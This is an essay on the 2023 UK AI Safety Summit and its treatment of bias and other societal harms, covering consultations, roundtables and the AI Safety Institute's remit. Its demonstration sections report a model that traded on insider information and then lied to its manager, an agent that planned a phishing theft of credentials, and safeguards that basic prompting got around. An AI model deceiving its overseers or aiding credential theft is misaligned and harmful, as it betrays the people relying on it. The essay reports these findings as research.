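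Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security "from the start". That is mostly true, but in November 2023 a DSIT official had told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that the institute would examine societal harms, including manipulation and trust, and would need ethicists to help. The institute's demonstration at Bletchley had been about bias. Birtwistle was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

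Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who by then chaired the Commons committee, saying that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning methods of checking that AI systems are safe and trustworthy. This repeats the 2023 argument that the work would be done elsewhere, with a different list of who would do it. The Challenge supports new ways of reducing bias, which helps companies that want to reduce it but does little about those that don't.

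He kept both of the summit's risks, misuse and loss of control. Most of the letter is about misuse, but he also cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", and wrote that the country must not ignore them.

The institute has since returned to some of the other harms. In AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, it describes a Societal Resilience team that studies how people use frontier AI and what goes wrong. The team started with four priorities:

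- relying too much on AI for critical decisions, such as running energy grids
- emotional dependence on chatbots, particularly among young and vulnerable people
- fraud and other crime
- instability in financial markets as AI agents make more of the decisions

The institute also wants to monitor AI's effects on information and the labour market, so it has returned to two of the three harms that the government set aside in 2023, misinformation and mass automation. The team chose its priorities by asking whether frontier AI could cause serious harm now or soon, and whether the team could realistically track and reduce that harm. Officials could have applied much the same test in 2023.

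Bias is not on either list. British law already covered it fairly well, unlike the other excluded harms, so leaving bias to regulators is easier to defend than leaving job losses to them. But a regulator usually gets involved after someone has suffered discrimination, whereas the institute can test a model before its release. The institute had already shown in 2023 that a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

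## What the October consultation and the programme changed

On 25 September 2023, the UK government published the summit's scope and announced four official events for people who might not get to attend the summit at Bletchley Park. UKTN's *UK unveils AI events ahead of safety summit* (2023) reported that the government wanted academics, charities and others to help "build out the topics" for the summit. The government promised in the scope document that the outcomes of these events would "feed directly into the summit planning". People who disagreed with leaving out bias, misinformation and job losses therefore had a chance to tell officials.

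Three weeks later, officials published a programme with a session on AI's effects on society, and bias was among its topics. But only two of the four events had taken place by then.

### Four events in a fortnight

| Date in October | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Alan Turing Institute | Britain's strengths in AI safety and openings for work with other countries |
| 12 | British Academy | AI for the public good |
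| 17 | techUK | Opportunities, risks and the technology industry's solutions |
| 25 | Royal Society | AI safety risks across the sciences |

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a private roundtable between researchers and DSIT officials. According to its *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), participants accepted that the summit would mostly be about frontier AI but urged policymakers to pay attention to near-term and medium-term risks too. They warned that "primarily spotlighting speculative, long-term risks" could make people doubt that anyone was dealing with present risks, and so make them more afraid of AI. They compared this with genetically modified crops, where poor public engagement had led to a backlash.

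This argument was well suited to a government that wanted people to use AI. Participants also wanted regulators to have the expertise and powers to step in quickly, and pointed out that Britain had taken several years to develop its online safety law. Ministers, however, were saying at the time that regulators needed no new powers.

The two later events could do little to shape the programme. techUK invited its members to a meeting to tell the government what a good outcome for the summit would look like, and closed registration because of high demand. The meeting took place the day after the programme came out. The Royal Society's event fell on the day the government published its discussion papers, a week before the summit. *Science in the age of AI* (Chowdhury, 2024) lists a second Royal Society workshop that month, on AI-generated disinformation, a subject the scope document had left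 to others.

DSIT published its own account of the consultation on 31 October, covering these four events and 20 others. It wrote that participants "broadly agreed" with the risks the summit was addressing, but also raised deepfakes, online harm, financial crime, discrimination, jobs and autonomous weapons. It pooled all the views without linking any of them to an event, and warned that some might have come from a single person, so readers can't tell how many people raised each concern.

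### Looking for an effect

DSIT claimed in this account that the government had "already sought to address some of the key issues" people had raised. It cited the summit, the Taskforce's latest progress report and the new AI Safety Institute as examples. It did not name anything that officials had changed because of the events.

The consultation and the programme did not change the summit's stated scope. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023), officials updated that document as late as 31 October, the eve of the summit, adding a list of confirmed attendees and an account of the consultation. They kept the paragraph explaining why bias, misinformation and automation belonged in other forums, even though the programme on the government's website included bias.

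The programme came out four days after the British Academy's roundtable. Officials are unlikely to have created a whole session for ministers and company heads in that time, though they could have added a word or two. They also had earlier reasons to think about AI's social effects. MPs had recommended a much broader agenda in August, and the Taskforce had announced in early September that it was bringing in people to develop tests of social effects. Officials had most likely planned the session before the consultation began, though the meeting on 12 October may have strengthened the case for it.

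The consultation more plausibly influenced the summit's decision to support a report on the evidence about AI's risks. Participants complained that this evidence was unclear, and DSIT reported that a "synthesised assessment" of it would bring significant benefits. Two days later, the countries at Bletchley agreed to support such a report, led by Yoshua Bengio. However, DSIT wrote its account just before the summit, and may have highlighted a request that the government already meant to grant.

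Officials' descriptions of the summit became broader during October. In September they had given two main risks, misuse and loss of control. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government's overview of good practice for companies, published on 27 October, said the summit would deal with risks "such as misuse, loss of control and societal harms". Nobody announced the third category or explained why it no longer duplicated the work of other forums.

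After the summit, two of the consultation's hosts, the British Academy and the Royal Society, evidently still thought it necessary to call for action on both AI's immediate effects on people's lives and longer-term concerns about existential risk. They did so with two other national academies in *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences). techUK (2023) wanted to return to what businesses need in order to adopt AI, such as skills, computing power and good data.

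### Eight roundtables and a panel

The first day opened with speeches, including one by Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair. Computer Weekly reported that he linked a ten-million-fold rise in computing power over ten years to the possibility of "catastrophic consequences". He also said that nobody in the room knew for sure whether the next increase would produce new capabilities or harms.

Delegates then split up for two rounds of roundtables. As the UK government set them out in the programme, the first four were about risks:

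1. misuse of frontier AI, including threats to biosecurity and cybersecurity
2. unpredictable advances in what frontier AI can do
3. loss of control over frontier AI
4. the integration of frontier AI into society, including election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequalities

The second four sessions covered what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The day ended with a panel on how AI could transform education.

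The fourth risk session restored part of what the scope document had set aside. Of the three harms that officials named in September, it explicitly covered bias. It covered misinformation less directly, through elections, and UKTN's *AI Safety Summit's day one agenda revealed* also listed "erosion of social trust" among the topics. Mass automation was still left out, since no session description mentions jobs.

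Officials also added global inequality, which they had not mentioned in the scope document. They may have been thinking of the countries they had invited. CSIS notes that Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia were among the countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. Governments like these had good reason to ask who would benefit from AI models that a few companies in rich countries were building.

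The sessions in each round ran in parallel, so a delegate who went to hear about bioweapons presumably missed the discussion of bias. About 150 people attended over the two days, compared with the 100 or so the government had planned for. The organisers kept the press out of the roundtables. According to CSIS, most of the civil society groups that came to London for the summit were not invited to it and met at the British Library instead.

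The main public record of the delegates' discussions is the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries that officials went over with the eight chairs and published the same day. The summaries do not identify speakers or report how many people agreed with each point.

### Misuse

The organisers opened each risk session with a demonstration by the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was then becoming the AI Safety Institute. In its second progress report, the Taskforce promised ten minutes on each of four subjects: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described the work in more detail the following February. Some of it came from outside partners, and the institute stressed that the purpose of the demonstrations "was not to present robust evaluations research". Emran Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology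 Committee that much of the work had not been peer reviewed.

For the work on misuse, experts from the security company Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into tasks and judged how well language models could do each one. They concluded that existing models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, but they did not compare this with what novices could do unaided. In another test, a model generated a highly convincing social media persona that could have spread disinformation, and the researchers thought someone could produce thousands more with very little effort.

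The institute also found that language models and web search often provided much the same information, though models could sometimes coach a user or help to fix a problem. But the models were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off. Safeguards gave little protection. In tests with the company Faculty AI, users immediately got help with a task that had both harmful and legitimate uses by applying basic prompting techniques.

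The most striking result was that the accuracy of language models on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Answering questions falls far short of making a weapon, but few people who saw these figures would have expected progress to stop.

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the misuse session. According to the session's summary, GPT-4 and similar systems make attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people, which matches the demonstrations fairly well. The summary also describes the risks to the public as "significant" and calls for "global and decisive action now". That urgency depends on the next models, which participants thought very likely to be more capable and easier for criminals to obtain.

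### Unpredictable advances

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unexpected leaps in capability. His group expected AI to keep surprising even its developers, partly because people can connect a model to other systems in more ways than anyone could test before release. The group wanted developers to test new models rigorously in secure conditions, and did not think the promise of benefits was a reason to hurry.

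They were also worried about openly released models, which developers cannot recall, but acknowledged that openness helps researchers and makes models more transparent. CSIS thought this scepticism was aimed almost entirely at Llama 2, which Meta had released in July.

### Loss of control

Three outside groups supplied the demonstrations for this session. METR told an agent to steal the login details of a university student who had volunteered as the target. The agent made a plan without further help, and in one attempt it researched the student accurately and drafted an email to trick him. It then failed to finish setting up an account to send the email from, and agents like it regularly got stuck.

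Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, had a language model manage a fictional company's shares. The model knew that insider trading was illegal. One simulated employee warned it that the company might go bankrupt, and another passed on a tip about a secret merger. The model bought shares on the tip 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it often lied, after reasoning in a private notepad that it would be better not to admit it.

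This result is memorable, but it comes from one invented situation in which researchers put the model under heavy pressure. The institute warned that nobody could infer from it how often models would behave this way in real use. A third demonstration, from Redwood Research, suggested that people could not rely on a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the discussion. Her group found existing systems "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting, usually failed at planning over time and could do little in the real world. According to the summary, "Current models do not present an existential risk". The group was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but could not rule out an existential threat from future models.

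That last finding repeats, almost word for word, what the Government Office for Science had written in Annex A a week earlier. Officials had probably drafted some of the text in advance, or the delegates had read the annex, so the finding isn't independent support for it.

The group went further than the UK government on what to do. The government recorded the group's view that greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable. But in the Chair's statement of 2 November, the government listed eight "more ambitious policies" for later summits to consider, which did not include a pause.

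The judgement of existing models was reasonable in 2023, but two of the three reasons for it soon went out of date. By early 2026 the best models could plan their way through long software tasks, and later that year agents attacked real companies without permission. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report still found that agents could not act alone for long enough to cause a real loss of control, but added that the time they could work unaided was "lengthening rapidly".

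### Society

The demonstration of societal harm had two parts. In the first, the institute repeated an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues on image generators, using newer and more varied models. The pictures had improved, but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly non-white faces.

The second part was the institute's own test of career advice, which Matt Clifford described to MPs the following week. Researchers invented teenagers with various school interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. A language model played the teenager's friend, as some apps do, and had to recommend one main career. The researchers chose career advice because a biased answer could plausibly affect how much someone earned.

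The published example is a teenager who likes French and history:

| Recommended career | Affluent parents | Less affluent parents |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomat | 93% | 13% |
| Historian | 4% | 74% |

The difference is large, even though the teenager's interests were the same. Clifford told MPs that the model gave "less ambitious advice" if the cues suggested a working-class user, which is a fair description if ambition means status or pay. But the institute gave figures for only this one example, so readers can't tell whether the French and history student was typical or the most dramatic case. It also did not name the model or publish the results for sex.

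Even so, this demonstration was closer to ordinary life than the insider trading one. A teenager might easily ask a chatbot for career advice. The model gave a biased answer without any pressure and, as Clifford said, the problem was "in the model, as is".

Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the session that followed. Her group concluded that existing frontier AI posed societal risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Delegates in the session on loss of control had found no existential risk from current models, but they were talking about human survival, while Schaake's group was talking about institutions and rights. Still, the strongest language about AI already in use came from Schaake's session, which covered subjects the government had originally left to others.

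The group wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI, and to set an example in how they evaluated the AI they bought. It also wanted tests to cover social effects and track how people use a model, and it asked governments to put citizens, including young people, on advisory boards.

The summary of this session repeats the programme's description almost word for word but leaves out "bias". The word appears only once in all eight summaries, in a sentence about using AI to address "societal bias". The omission may have been careless editing, and fairness and equality cover some of the same ground. Still, it is odd that none of the six points officials published on the session includes anything its members said about biased models.

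### The second round

Social concerns also came up in the sessions on solutions. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, chaired the session for national policymakers, where participants wanted governments to address misuse, loss of control and "wider societal harms" together. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the session for scientists. Her group wanted better models that are safe by design, with off-switches that nobody can remove, and thought companies should have to show that their products are safe. When reporting back, McLean left inclusivity until last "because it's the most important", and warned against letting AI concentrate power as the internet had.

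Michelle Donelan's session on developers concluded that companies needed better safety policies within "months, not years", and that these policies could not replace regulation. Speaking to reporters, Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, compared the companies' presentations to "school kids marking their own homework" and said the discussions had convinced her of the need to regulate as fast as possible. She also wanted trade unions and ordinary people at future summits, because AI would change workplaces and healthcare.

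### Was bias excluded?

On 8 November the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford whether the main players understood that bias was a risk. He replied that each roundtable had begun with a presentation and that, "contrary to reports about us excluding this topic", one had been on bias and social harms.

He was right that bias had a place at the summit. Officials had named bias in the programme more than two weeks beforehand, and the Taskforce had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating the social harms of AI models.

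The exclusion described in the reports came from the government, which had announced it in September, named bias as one of the harms it was leaving to others, and never withdrew the statement. Clifford could have credited officials with changing their minds, but he made it sound as if the critics had misunderstood.

Bias also got much less attention than the two original risks. Misuse and loss of control each had its own session, while bias shared one with elections, crime, online safety and global inequality. In the Chair's statement, the government reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Those were the subjects of every risk session except the fourth, which included bias.

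The same statement does say that participants wanted current harms, including bias and discrimination, tackled with the "same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks. It also records disagreement about which risks should come first, so "particularly pressing" was the British government's summary of a divided meeting. CSIS called the question of which risks to put first the greatest point of contention during and after the summit.

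It is less clear whether the testing agreement on the second day covered bias. Clifford told MPs that it covered "the most extreme risks", which would leave out biased career advice. The AI Safety Institute later described it as covering areas "such as national security and societal impacts", and made societal impacts one of the four subjects of its first tests. Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, led the work on societal impacts. The institute planned to build on the career experiment by studying how people use these systems in practice. Bias therefore became part of the government's work on frontier AI, which mattered more than a share of one roundtable, and remained so until ministers removed it from the institute's remit in February 2025.
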